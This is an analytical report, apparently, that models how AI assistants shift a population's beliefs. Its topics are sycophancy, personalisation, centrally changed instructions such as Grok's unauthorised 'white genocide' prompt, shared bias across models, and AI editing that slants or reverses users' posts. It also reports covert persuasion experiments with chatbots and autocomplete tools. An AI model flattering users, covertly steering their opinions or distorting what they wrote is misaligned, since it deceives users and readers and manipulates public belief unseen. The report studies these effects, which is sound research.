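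The two explanations lead to very different forecasts for a widely used assistant. If people return to their own original views, they will keep doing so however many others use the AI, and the pull stays at 4%. If their friends bring them back, this will stop once the friends use the same AI, and the pull rises towards 100% over several years. Experiments that assign individuals to an AI can't distinguish these cases. Researchers would have to assign whole communities, so that a person's friends hear the same arguments, then stop the arguments and check whether the community's average belief returns to its starting point.

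## How an AI's ties to its users differ from ties between people

The forecasts so far have treated an AI as an unusually popular person. A person in DeGroot's model holds one belief at a time and passes it on unchanged to everyone who listens. An assistant writes a separate answer for each user, its developer can change all of those answers overnight, and users decide what to ask it. These features affect different terms of the model, and they don't all change the AI's influence in the same direction.

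### Answers that lean towards the user

An AI's answer often depends on what the user already thinks. The usual name for this is sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with the view the user already holds. Suppose that a share κ of each reply repeats the user's present belief x, and the rest reflects the AI's position:

reply = κx + (1 − κ)ν

Here κ is the weight the AI's reply gives to the user's own belief. (Earlier, κ described an AI's return to its original position.) A user who gives the reply a weight of β therefore gives the AI's position a weight of only β(1 − κ), and the remaining βκ goes back to the user's own belief. For example, if the user puts the chance of a recession at 40%, the AI's position is 80% and κ is 0.8, the reply is 48%. With β at 5%, the user moves 0.4 percentage points. If the AI had stated its position plainly, the user would have moved 2 points.

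The pull of a fixed AI on an anchored population follows from putting β(1 − κ) in place of β in the earlier formula:

pull = (1 − λ)β(1 − κ) / [λ + (1 − λ)β(1 − κ)]

With β = 5%, this gives:

| Sycophancy (κ) | Pull at λ = 0.3 | Rounds to cover half the distance at λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 14 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 27 |
| 0.8 | 2.3% | 69 |
| 0.95 | 0.6% | 277 |

Sycophancy greatly reduces the pull if people keep some weight on their starting views. If they keep none, it only delays the AI.

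The donation experiment by Maier and colleagues gives a rough idea of how large κ can be. The model's suggestions in conversation averaged only about £6 more than people gave without advice. When the researchers asked it directly, its answer was about £67 more. If the amount people gave without advice represents what users had in mind, κ was about 0.9. But the model may instead give everyone more moderate advice in conversation, whatever they think, in which case its real position and κ were both lower.

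Friends flatter each other too, so this is a difference of degree. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026), a review of chatbot research, cites a finding that sycophantic chatbots endorse users' views almost 50% more than people who judge the same situation.

A completely sycophantic AI (κ = 1) doesn't push its users towards any particular position, but it can still change what a population agrees on. It repeats each user's own beliefs back to them, which makes them slower to change, and in DeGroot's model people who change more slowly have more influence on the consensus. If a user gives such an AI 20% of their weight, taken proportionally from everyone they listen to (including themselves), their influence relative to non-users is 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 times what it would otherwise be. If the AI's heaviest users hold unusual views, the consensus moves towards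 those views.

### Whether sycophancy drives people apart

Many people worry that an agreeable AI will do worse than echo its users and will push them further in the direction they already lean. In the formula this means κ > 1, so the weight on ν is negative and the reply lies beyond the user's belief, on the side away from ν. Two users on opposite sides of ν would then move apart, whereas with κ < 1 they would move closer together.

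Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, ran an experiment that can distinguish these cases. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money, how much to give to a stranger, or what a company will earn. After participants said which way they were leaning on a decision, the researchers randomly assigned them to no conversation, a conversation of about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or one of the same length with a chatbot instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

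The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Without a conversation, people with opposite leanings made choices 1.03 standard deviations apart, and the ordinary chatbot still reduced that gap by 0.22. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected the gap to widen. With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the considerations supported the user's leaning, and the gap shrank by only 0.03, which is indistinguishable from no change.

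These numbers give an estimate of the effective weight, β(1 − κ), because if everyone moves that fraction of the way to the same position, the gap between any two people shrinks by the same fraction. The ordinary chatbot's effective weight was about 0.22 ÷ 1.03 = 0.21, and the more sycophantic one's was about 0.03. If users gave both chatbots the same β, the extra sycophancy removed roughly 85% of the effect, though the margin of error is wide. The ordinary chatbot raised more supporting than opposing considerations in 28 of the 30 tasks, but it appeared, even weakly, to drive choices apart in only one. κ > 1 therefore seems to be rare in short conversations about such decisions, but the experiment can't rule it out for someone who discusses a grievance with a chatbot every night for months.

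Users may also see through the flattery. Someone who knows that κ is 0.8 can work backwards from a reply of 48% to a position of (48% − 0.8 × 40%) ÷ 0.2 = 80%, and give that position weight β. The effective weight is then the full β, so sycophancy has no effect on pull. Conlon and Schwardmann propose a similar explanation, in which only sycophancy beyond what users expect weakens the effect. They found that people who use AI at least weekly converged more after a conversation than people who use it less, which is consistent with experience teaching users to discount agreement. If so, the 2% in the table is too low for experienced users, and the assistant's pull on them would lie between 2% and 10%.

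A developer might make an assistant more agreeable so that people use it more. At κ = 0.8, β would have to be five times as large to make up for the lost pull. That seems unlikely, because participants in the experiment rated the more sycophantic chatbot as slightly less useful and were slightly less willing to talk to it again. Ghosh and colleagues cite research that found the opposite, with users trusting and preferring agreeable chatbots. Both results could hold if people like the level of agreement they are used to and dislike more of it. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, including leading ones from 2026. Each was sycophantic on average, but sycophancy has shown no significant trend since 2024.

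### Answers that depend on who is asking

An assistant that knows something about its user could in principle flatter them more precisely. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested nine models with and without an invented description of the user, which included details such as age, job and personality. Another model compared each pair of replies. If the description made no difference, the personalised reply would win half the comparisons.

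When users asked for personal advice, the personalised reply was more accepting of their framing of the problem than the unpersonalised reply in only 27% of comparisons. The models used information about the user to question the premise. When users agreed or disagreed with a model in a debate, the personalised reply was more open to their position in 70% of comparisons. On posts where people asked whether they had behaved badly, personalisation made the replies warmer but didn't change how the models assigned blame.

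In the model, personalisation thus seems to lower κ when the AI gives advice, which would increase pull, and to raise κ when the AI argues with the user as an equal, which would reduce pull. Kelley and Riedl simulated their users, so the study shows which way the replies changed but not how far real people would have moved.

An assistant's answers can also vary for reasons unrelated to the user's beliefs, such as the language of the question. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, asked leading models to vote on 48 real Swiss referendums, using the government's booklets in German, French, Italian and Romansh. Consistency across the four languages ranged from 50% for a Mistral model to 98% for GPT-5.4. Where the answers differ, the same assistant is in effect two nodes with different positions, one for German speakers and one for French speakers. This can sustain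 disagreement between the two communities, as rival assistants would.

### One change that reaches everyone

An AI assistant's answers can change for every user at once, whereas people rarely all change their minds in the same hour. On May 14, 2025, an xAI employee changed the instructions given to the company's chatbot Grok on the social network X. According to the company's statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, the change was unauthorised and "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic".

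Grok began answering questions about baseball, video games and the name of a streaming service by bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that the country's government strongly denies. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025), the computer scientist Jen Golbeck posted a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?", and received an answer about attacks on white farmers. Golbeck noted that the replies kept making nearly identical points, although chatbots' answers usually vary. NBC DFW (2025) reported that CNBC got the same kind of reply using several accounts. By the next morning, the replies had changed.

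In DeGroot's model, the errors of many separate advisers mostly cancel. Suppose a million people each consult a different friend and give that friend's belief 5% of the weight in their own, and the friends' errors are independent with a standard deviation of 20 points. The error this adds to the population's average belief has a standard deviation of 0.001 points. If they all consult one assistant instead, give it the same weight, and its error also has a standard deviation of 20 points, the error added to the average has a standard deviation of 1 point.

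How far a sudden change moves people also depends on how long it lasts. If λ = 0.3, β = 5%, and the provider moves the AI's position by 50 points for one round, the average belief moves by 1.75 points, and less than a quarter of a point remains five rounds after the provider reverses the change. If the provider never reverses it, the average eventually moves by 5.2 points. A brief, conspicuous episode like Grok's therefore probably matters much less than a small change that nobody notices.

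The instruction also made users more likely to see an answer on the topic, because Grok raised it without being asked, which is how people caught it so quickly. The covert chatbot of Velez and colleagues raised its topic only where it fitted, and in eight weeks it reached just 60% of the people it was meant to persuade. A provider who wants to steer beliefs faces a trade-off between reaching more people and escaping notice. Grok's replies were also public. If they had been private, each user would have seen only their own odd answer.

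Central control doesn't alter the pull formula for a fixed AI, but it lets the provider set ν and change it at any time. If the AI learns from its users, the provider can also keep its pull high by restoring its original position whenever it drifts. The random walk that traces beliefs back to their sources should therefore go one step past the AI, to whoever can edit its instructions.

A newspaper owner has similar power, but readers can compare copies of the newspaper. After the May episode, xAI began to publish Grok's instructions so that outsiders could make a similar check. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported that another central update went wrong in July 2025, and some of Grok's replies contained Nazi references. The programmer Simon Willison found that the published history of Grok's instructions didn't include a line that xAI blamed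 for this.

### Several assistants that lean the same way

People can protect themselves from one provider's mistakes by using several assistants, but only if the assistants' positions differ. Suppose everyone gives 5% of their social weight to each of two fixed AIs, and λ is 0.3. If both AIs hold the same position, they act as one AI with a weight of 10%, and the pull is 19%, compared with 10% for a single AI with a weight of 5%. If their positions lie equally far on either side of the population's average, the average doesn't move.

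On general political questions, the assistants seem to lean the same way. Barmettler gave 66 models a questionnaire that Swiss politicians fill in before elections, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. All 66 models were in one narrow region to the left of parliament's centre. The main models from 19 families had an average agreement score of 92.3% with one another, compared with 88.6% for politicians within the same party. Chinese and Western models didn't differ detectably.

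When asked about actual referendum proposals, most of the models instead agreed more with centrist parties than with the left, and they differed more among themselves. GPT-5.4 chose the side that won in 98% of votes and Grok in 60%. Grok and the Mistral model voted no on more than 80% of proposals, whether these came from the left or the right. A forecast of pull on a specific ballot measure therefore needs the assistants' answers about that measure, because their scores on a general political test could give the wrong value for ν.

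Forecasts of events show a similar overlap. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. If the three models' errors are equal in size, averaging their forecasts reduces the typical error by only 8%, compared with 42% if the errors were independent. Asking one model repeatedly also helps little. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of the same model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

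Some of this correlation would exist among any sensible forecasters, because a surprising event makes them all wrong in the same direction. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, shows that estimates of excess agreement between models can almost disappear depending on the baseline an analyst chooses. Comparisons of the models' writing also need a baseline. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared open-ended answers from 23 models in 13 languages and found an average similarity of 0.750 between different models and 0.857 between repeated answers from one model. Much of the 0.750 probably reflects the shared question, because *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) found that even distinct ideas score 0.70 to 0.72 if they answer the same prompt. The two papers' scores may not be strictly comparable, however.

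Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, applied 25 measures to 18 models and concluded that the models "say similar things in different words". Models released between 2024 and 2026 became more repetitive individually, but they didn't generally become more alike. The differences between models changed significantly on 21 measures and grew on 14 of those. However, none of these measures captures which position a text takes, and essays for and against rent control can share most of their topics and vocabulary while pulling readers in opposite directions.

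Agreement between assistants can also lead people to give them more weight, since people tend to count overlapping sources as separate ones. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often independent advisers should disagree. If twenty advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certainly right, yet at least two advisers will dissent in 61% of cases. If a panel of assistants rarely splits on hard questions, its members therefore probably share errors.

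Spiro looked for signs that the models' common errors had reached people. For 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, he compared the human forecasts just before the launch with those about three months after it. After allowing for forecasts' tendency to move towards the truth over time, he found that the human average had moved 2.3% of the way towards the models' forecasts, with a confidence interval from −2.7% to 7.3%. This comes close to measuring pull directly, but it is a weak test because Metaculus forecasters were much more accurate than the models and had little reason to copy them, few people had used ChatGPT for long, and the models' forecasts came from later models than the one people could have consulted.

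### Users choose the questions

An assistant mostly answers what it is asked, whereas a friend also brings up subjects the listener never asked about. The chance c that a person sees the assistant's answer, and with it β, therefore varies by question. Political topics rarely come up in ordinary use, so the assistant's pull on beliefs about most of them is low, but it can be high on the few questions people do ask it.

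Averaging β over questions hides this. Suppose people give an AI a weight of 20% on one question out of 100 and never consult it on the other 99. The average β is 0.2%, which at λ = 0.3 would give a pull of 0.5% on every question. The actual pull is 32% on the one question and zero on the rest.

An AI's pull on a population also depends on who uses it. People presumably consult an AI more often when they are unsure, and unsure people are easier to move. Suppose a population mixes completely, half the people have λ = 0.1 and half have λ = 0.5, and both halves start with the same average belief. If everyone gives a fixed AI a weight of 5%, the pull is 10%. If only the less anchored half (λ = 0.1) uses it, with a weight of 10%, the pull is 13%. If only the more anchored half uses it, with the same 10% weight, the pull is 8%. The average β and the average λ are the same in all three cases.

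Users could instead prefer to consult AI on the questions where it changes their minds least. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this by asking participants, before each decision, whether they would rather talk to an AI about that decision or a later one. They found no sign that people preferred to discuss the decisions on which AI narrowed disagreement least.

Even on one topic, c can depend on which side the AI takes. Arguments for a universal basic income were easier to fit into conversations with Velez and colleagues' chatbot than arguments against it. Basic income came up at least once with 65% of the people the chatbot was meant to persuade to support the policy, and in 3.0 conversations per person on average. For people it was meant to persuade to oppose the policy, the figures were 56% and 1.8. Two assistants with the same number of users but opposite positions could therefore have different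 pulls, because one side's arguments fit more naturally into answers to everyday questions.

### When asking an AI replaces asking a person

People who give weight to an AI must give less to something else. In Liu and Sinchaisri's forecasting game, the weight came mostly from their other adviser. If this also holds outside the laboratory, an assistant will mainly reduce the weight people give to friends, colleagues and online forums.

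There is little evidence that an AI assistant replaces the people its users would otherwise ask for advice. Maier and colleagues' participants preferred the AI's advice to a stranger's. In the chat logs, the AI gave more facts and more often stated its opinion and gave reasons for it, which may explain the preference. But we can't tell from a preference in an experiment whom people would otherwise have asked. The experiment also didn't compare the AI with participants' friends, and only 64% of the people who talked to a human adviser believed that they were talking to a human.

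The effect on T is easier to work out. Let b be the share of a person's total weight that goes to a fixed AI, which equals (1 − λ)β. The pull is then b/(λ + b). At λ = 0.3 and β = 5%, b is 3.5% and the pull is 10%. Suppose b then rises by 10 percentage points, to 13.5%. If the AI replaces conversation, the added weight comes from other people and the pull rises to 31%. If it replaces a person's own judgement, the weight comes from their starting views, so λ falls to 0.2 and the pull rises to 40%.

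If people talk to friends less but don't give the AI any more weight, the population's average belief ends up in the same place, provided everyone uses the AI equally and keeps the same anchoring. This is because their friends were moving towards the AI as well. Friends limit how far a person moves towards the AI only if they don't use it themselves. Suppose half the population uses the AI, with λ = 0.3 and β = 5%, users and non-users start with the same average belief, and everyone listens to both groups equally. The pull is then 5.5%. If users stop listening to non-users while non-users still listen to them, it rises to 8.0%. If neither group listens to the other, it falls to 5.2%, because the AI's position no longer reaches non-users. Someone who stops reading a forum but still posts there would contribute to the rise, and someone who leaves it altogether would contribute to the fall.

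A crowd also becomes less accurate when its members lose ties to each other. In the earlier network of mutual, equal ties, the influence of an AI that everyone consults rises from 8.3% to 14.3% when each person has five friends instead of ten. The consensus of a very large population is then as accurate as the average of 49 independent opinions, down from 144.

### What a single centrality score can absorb

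Eigenvector centrality can account for any difference between AI and human ties that amounts to a fixed change in the weights. Sycophancy is such a difference if κ doesn't depend on the user's belief. The AI's column then gets β(1 − κ), βκ is added to the user's own entry, and solving s = sT gives the AI's influence as before. The loss of human ties is also a fixed change once people have settled into their new habits. Assistants that share a position can be merged into one node whose influence is the sum of theirs. Leaving them separate would understate the danger to accuracy, because three assistants with 5% influence each add three times as much variance to the consensus when their errors are identical as when their errors are independent.

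Because users choose which topics to discuss with an assistant, the model needs a separate weight matrix, and so a separate influence score, for each question. An assistant might have almost no influence on beliefs about abortion and a large influence on beliefs about a local judicial race, and an average of the two scores would be wrong for both. A score also fails if the weights depend on what people currently believe, as they do if users who already agree with an AI ignore it, or if the AI gives way only to users who push back.

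The influence score captures only part of a provider's central control over an AI. It measures the effect of a node's starting belief, but a provider can change the AI's output in any later round. In a network that reaches consensus, a single 50-point change in the output of an AI with 10% influence eventually moves everyone by 5 points, so the score gives the size of the effect, but not when the provider will make the change or in which direction. For a fixed AI in an unanchored population, the score is 100% from the start, so it can't be used to tell whether a one-day change will move people by half a point or by 50.

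## What happens when AI rewrites or explains what people say to each other

When someone has an AI assistant polish a post before publishing it, the assistant's wording can influence readers who never use the assistant themselves. A reader might also ask an assistant to explain a post, and then gets the assistant's account of what the writer said. In both cases the AI is part of the connection between two people and has no row or column of its own in the weight matrix. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, measured how AI editing changes the opinions in a text, then modelled how those changes would affect a population's opinions.

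### Edits that change the message

Tsirtsis and colleagues took posts and single-sentence arguments that people had written for or against 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and atheism. They asked nine language models to improve the posts and to turn the arguments into posts, using ordinary requests such as "Make the following post more engaging". They also instructed the models to keep the user's voice and meaning.

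The researchers scored the opinion in each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) using five embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. For each model, they compared the text's list with the average lists for known supporting and known opposing texts to get a confidence that the text was in favour. The score is a weighted average of the five confidences. It was on the correct side for 87% of the human posts and 90% of the arguments. The bias of an edit is the text's score after the edit minus its score before.

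Google's Gemma 3 12B shifted posts in favour of every topic in the post-improvement task except atheism. Most of the other models leaned in similar directions, though Qwen3-8B was close to neutral on everything except feminism. These results leave out edits that reversed the writer's position, because a user would probably not publish them. Such reversals were common, and they mostly went in the direction of the bias:

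| Topic | Model | Against became in favour | In favour became against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 0.4% |
| Feminism | GPT-5.6 Luna | 19% | 0.9% |
| Gun control | Gemma 3 12B | 32% | 0.2% |
| Gun control | GPT-5.6 Luna | 21% | 0.6% |
| Death penalty | Gemma 3 12B | 0.3% | 22% |
| Death penalty | GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.6% | 11% |

GPT-5.6 Luna is much newer than Gemma 3 and reversed fewer posts, but its reversals on these topics were still lopsided.

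In some reversals, the model seems to have missed sarcasm. One model took a post that mocked alarm about cracking ice, with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax, and turned it into an earnest warning with a hashtag calling for climate action. Some of the bias may also come from a habit of being positive. Gemma's edits made posts about Hillary Clinton more favourable to her and posts about Donald Trump more favourable to him, which is hard to explain as a political preference. That habit could also explain the exception for atheism, since several pro-atheism posts mocked religion and the models turned them into respectful remarks about faith.

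One weakness of the scores is that they measure how confident the classifiers are about which side a text is on, not how strongly the writer holds the view. For example, a wry post about being called ugly for wanting a better world, tagged as feminist, scored 0.70. After one model rewrote it as a proud declaration, it scored 0.97. The new version is plainer, but it's unclear whether it expresses a more feminist opinion. Plainer writing can't account for the whole bias, though, because if editing only made each side's posts plainer, the changes would roughly cancel in a sample with equal numbers on each side.

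A model's stated opinion on a topic only partly predicts how it edits posts about it. Tsirtsis and colleagues also asked each model to write a statement about each topic and scored the statements in the same way. These scores had a moderate positive correlation with the editing bias, with exceptions such as atheism, where the models expressed favourable opinions but tended to edit posts against it. A forecaster therefore has to compare texts before and after editing to find the AI's position as an editor, rather than rely on a questionnaire.

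### What readers notice

The embedding scores could reflect something that human readers would ignore. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested how people judge writers who use AI. In the study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version from the writer's paragraph, notes or numerical rating, and the writer could edit it. Separate readers, who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI, judged the writers to be 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale when the writers had used AI. The readers also judged them to be more confident, more optimistic and less angry.

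Writers edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and in 63% of cases they preferred the AI version to their own. Warning them that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme didn't reliably change either figure, and instructing the model to preserve the writer's stance didn't significantly reduce the distortion. Röttger and colleagues roughly halved it by generating several versions and picking the one that a trained model predicted would distort the writer's stance least. But writers then preferred the AI's paragraph in only 49% of cases, down from 59%, so a company has some reason to leave the distortion in.

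This study supports the assumption that people publish what the AI gives them, but the distortion it found makes everyone sound more extreme, which pushes opposing messages apart. The bias that Tsirtsis and colleagues measured instead moves messages on both sides in the same direction. An edit can do both at once. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) offers some evidence that AI edits move texts in a common direction. When GPT-5 mini revised people's essays, even under instructions to make minimal edits, the essays' meanings changed a lot and mostly in the same direction. People's own revisions produced smaller and more varied shifts.

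### The invisible neighbour

Tsirtsis and colleagues describe the edit with a simple equation. If a person's belief is x, their readers see

y = mx + (1 − m)ν

where m is the share of the writer's belief that survives the edit. The AI's position ν is the one opinion that editing leaves unchanged. With m = 0.95 and ν = 80%, a writer who puts the chance of a recession at 40% appears to put it at 42%.

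Now put this message into the Friedkin-Johnsen model, in which people keep a weight λ on their starting belief. A person reads edited messages, so their next belief is

λ × (starting belief) + (1 − λ) × (weighted average of the messages they read)

Every message contains the same term, (1 − m)ν. The weights a person gives to other people add up to one, so averaging the messages leaves that term unchanged, and the average is

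m × (weighted average of the writers' beliefs) + (1 − m) × ν

This is exactly what the person would hear if they read everyone's unedited beliefs with a total weight of m and gave the remaining 1 − m to one more source whose belief is always ν. Tsirtsis and colleagues call this source an "invisible neighbor". It is the fixed AI from earlier in the report, with β = 1 − m, so the same formula gives its pull if everyone is equally anchored and ties are balanced:

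pull = (1 − λ)(1 − m) / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)]

At λ = 0.3 and m = 0.95, the pull is 10.4%, the same as when everyone consults the AI and gives it 5% of their weight.

Despite the equivalence, the two roles differ in practice. People can give less weight to an assistant they distrust, but not to a neighbour they don't know is there. The pull depends on how much of what people read has been through the AI, not on how many readers use it. Suppose that a tenth of the accounts on a platform write 80% of what everyone reads, and that these accounts and the rest start with the same average belief. If only the first group uses the AI, β is 0.8 × 5% = 4%, and the pull at λ = 0.3 is 8.5%. If only the other nine-tenths use it, β is 1% and the pull is 2.3%. In each case non-users move as much as users.

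The outward push that Röttger and colleagues found corresponds to an m above 1, which gives the invisible neighbour a negative weight. If opinions are evenly balanced around ν, the average stays where it is. But if people mostly read what their own side writes, the two sides end up further apart than they would without the AI.

### How a small bias grows

A single edit moves the average message by (1 − m) times the distance from the population's average belief to ν. Tsirtsis and colleagues call this the one-off bias. They proved that, under the same conditions as the pull formula, the eventual shift in the average belief is the one-off bias multiplied by

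(1 − λ) / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)]

At λ = 0.3 and m = 0.95, the factor is 0.7 ÷ 0.335, or about 2.1. In the recession example, if everyone starts at 40%, the AI's edit adds 2 points to each message in the first round. Readers give messages 70% of their weight, so their beliefs rise by 1.4 points. They then write from these higher beliefs, and the AI edits their messages again. The second round adds another 0.93 points, the third 0.62, and so on, with each increase 0.665 times the last. The total is 4.2 points, more than half of which comes in the first two rounds.

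The factor is above 1 only if m(1 − λ) is greater than λ. At m = 0.95, λ must be below about 0.49. Populations anchored more firmly than that move less than the messages did.

A large factor is also not the same as a large effect:

| Share of belief that survives the edit (m) | Factor at λ = 0.3 | Pull at λ = 0.3 | Factor at λ = 0.05 | Pull at λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.3 | 2% | 16 | 16% |
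| 0.95 | 2.1 | 10% | 9.7 | 49% |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 32% | 4.0 | 79% |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 54% | 1.8 | 90% |

Heavier editing increases the pull. It also reduces the factor, because the first edit already covers much of the distance. The pull is therefore better for comparing an editing tool with other kinds of AI influence.

### The simulated network

Because real edits aren't linear and real ties aren't balanced, Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated the process on a network of 81,306 Twitter users and about 1.8 million follower ties, using curves fitted to Gemma 3 12B's actual edits. They gave users starting opinions clustered around 0.25 and 0.75 and ran the model for 100 rounds. Some users' opinions kept changing throughout, but the average settled, and it shifted more when the editing bias was stronger.

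For abortion, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias across a range of settings, in all of which 60% of users had the AI edit every message they sent on the topic. The shift was larger when users were less anchored to their original views. In the straight-line formula, the factor cannot exceed (1 − λ)/λ, which is 2.3 at λ = 0.3, and a factor of 8.9 requires λ to be below about 0.1. This limit is only a rough guide to a simulation with curved edits and unbalanced ties, but it suggests that a factor of 8.9 applies to people with little attachment to their original views. The follow-up surveys on AI persuasion were consistent with a λ of 0.3 or more, unless people's friends brought them back to those views.

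The 60% is also an assumption. Writers in Röttger and colleagues' experiment often preferred the AI's paragraph, but the experiment gave it to them. People posting on their own have to choose to use the tool, and the platform may withdraw it. LinkedIn has since replaced its post-improvement feature, one of Tsirtsis and colleagues' main examples, with a proofreader. Lower adoption would presumably make the shift smaller. However, in a variant of the model where people used the AI less as their opinions became stronger, the average opinion moved further in the direction of the bias.

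The simulation also treats the classifiers' confidence as if it were a belief. If an edit raises a post's score from 0.70 to 0.97, the simulated readers respond as if the writer had become much more supportive, though real readers might only find the post clearer. Tsirtsis and colleagues measured the bias in the texts but calculated the shift in opinion from it, and no experiment has yet checked that shift on a real network. They call for a large study on a live platform.

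The model leaves out two things, which makes the size of the shift harder to judge. First, it gives a message the same weight whether or not AI has edited it. In another of Röttger and colleagues' experiments, with 7,996 readers, AI-written paragraphs moved people's views 1.4 points further than human ones on a 100-point scale. The advantage was 2.9 points where the AI had distorted the writer's paragraph most, and there was no detectable advantage where it had distorted it least. Readers may therefore give the most weight to the most altered messages, which would increase the AI's pull. Second, the model keeps the network fixed, whereas *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) proposes that mediation can change who talks to whom and bring people with different opinions into contact. With balanced ties and equal anchoring, that would reduce disagreement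 without changing the AI's pull on the average.

### When writing changes the writer

In the invisible-neighbour model, an edit changes what readers see but not what the writer believes. Experiments on writing with an AI suggest that the writer's belief can change too, at least when the assistant makes suggestions as people type.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant, based on the early model GPT-3, that kept suggesting how their text might continue. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to argue for one side. People with an assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue its side in their posts. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured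 social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone.

The effect on the text was largest among people who finished quickly, but it was still clear among those who took four to six minutes, so haste explains only part of it. Most people didn't notice the slant. Only 10% of those whose views matched it said the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose views opposed it.

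*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments by some of the same researchers, with 2,582 participants in total. In the first, suggestions that favoured standardised testing moved people's attitudes by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Attitudes shifted even among the 30% or so who accepted none of the suggestions, and reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect. The second experiment recorded people's views weeks in advance, on topics such as the death penalty and fracking, and again found a shift towards the assistant's side. Telling people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift.

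If the assistant's position was 2.5 points from the average participant's, which is a guess, a half-point shift implies a weight of about 0.2. That is close to the weight people gave a chatbot that openly argued against their view of basic income. A weight of 0.2 is probably far too high for an ordinary editing tool, because the researchers made these assistants argue one side and measured attitudes soon after participants wrote. A tool that edits a finished post also gives the writer less chance to adopt its arguments while drafting.

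Even a small effect on writers would add to the pull. Suppose λ = 0.3, m = 0.95, and editing also moves each writer 2% of the way towards ν in every round. The weight on ν then rises from 5% to 6.9%, and the pull rises from 10% to 14%.

### One instruction in "Explain this post"

X, formerly Twitter, has a button that asks Grok to explain a post. The company publishes the instructions behind it, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could rebuild the feature and test it. They selected 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts from 2016 that were still online. Grok explained each post five times, in three short points each time, which gave 1,170 claims. GPT-5.4 then classified each claim as supportive of abortion, opposed to it, or neutral.

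For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the writer's side and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the writer's side and 4% opposed it. Tsirtsis and colleagues estimated that Grok backed pro-life posts 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice ones, with a credible interval from 9 to 38 points.

They then removed X's four guidelines for a good answer one at a time. The slant came mainly from the third, an instruction for Grok to give "truthful and based insights" and to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary. Including it widened the gap in support by 20 points. Without it, the remaining slant was too small to distinguish from zero. Another guideline, a request for relevant scientific studies, made Grok's claims less neutral but didn't produce the same slant.

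These figures give rough values for m and ν. If a pro-choice text scores 1, a neutral one 0 and a pro-life one −1, Grok's claims averaged about 0.25 for pro-choice posts and −0.55 for pro-life posts, which gives an m of about 0.4 and a ν of about −0.25. The explanations therefore kept about 40% of a post's stance and pulled the rest towards a position about a quarter of the way from neutral to pro-life. If 5% of what people read about abortion reached them only through such explanations, β would be 0.05 × 0.6 = 3%, and the pull towards that position would be 6.5% at λ = 0.3. But readers also see the post itself, so the true figure is probably lower.

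The audit covers only one topic and 78 old posts. It measured what Grok wrote, not what readers came to believe, but it shows that a platform can change ν with one line of text, without changing the model. The unauthorised instruction of May 2025 made Grok raise one subject in unrelated conversations, and users noticed within a day. The tilt in the explanations was much harder to see, because each claim was relevant to its post and the pattern appeared only when researchers compared hundreds of explanations. According to Tsirtsis and colleagues, neither the EU's AI Act nor its Digital Services Act clearly requires companies to look for this kind of bias.

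## What happens when the AI is retrained on the beliefs it has shaped

Developers train later models on text from the web, including posts that earlier models edited. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. An assistant's successors also learn from text that its users write after it has influenced their beliefs.

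Two models published in 2026 add this kind of loop to belief averaging. In the first, an AI learns from a weighted average of everyone's beliefs and gives everyone the same answer. In the second, a platform shows each person an accurate prediction of that person's own opinion.

### An AI with no view of its own

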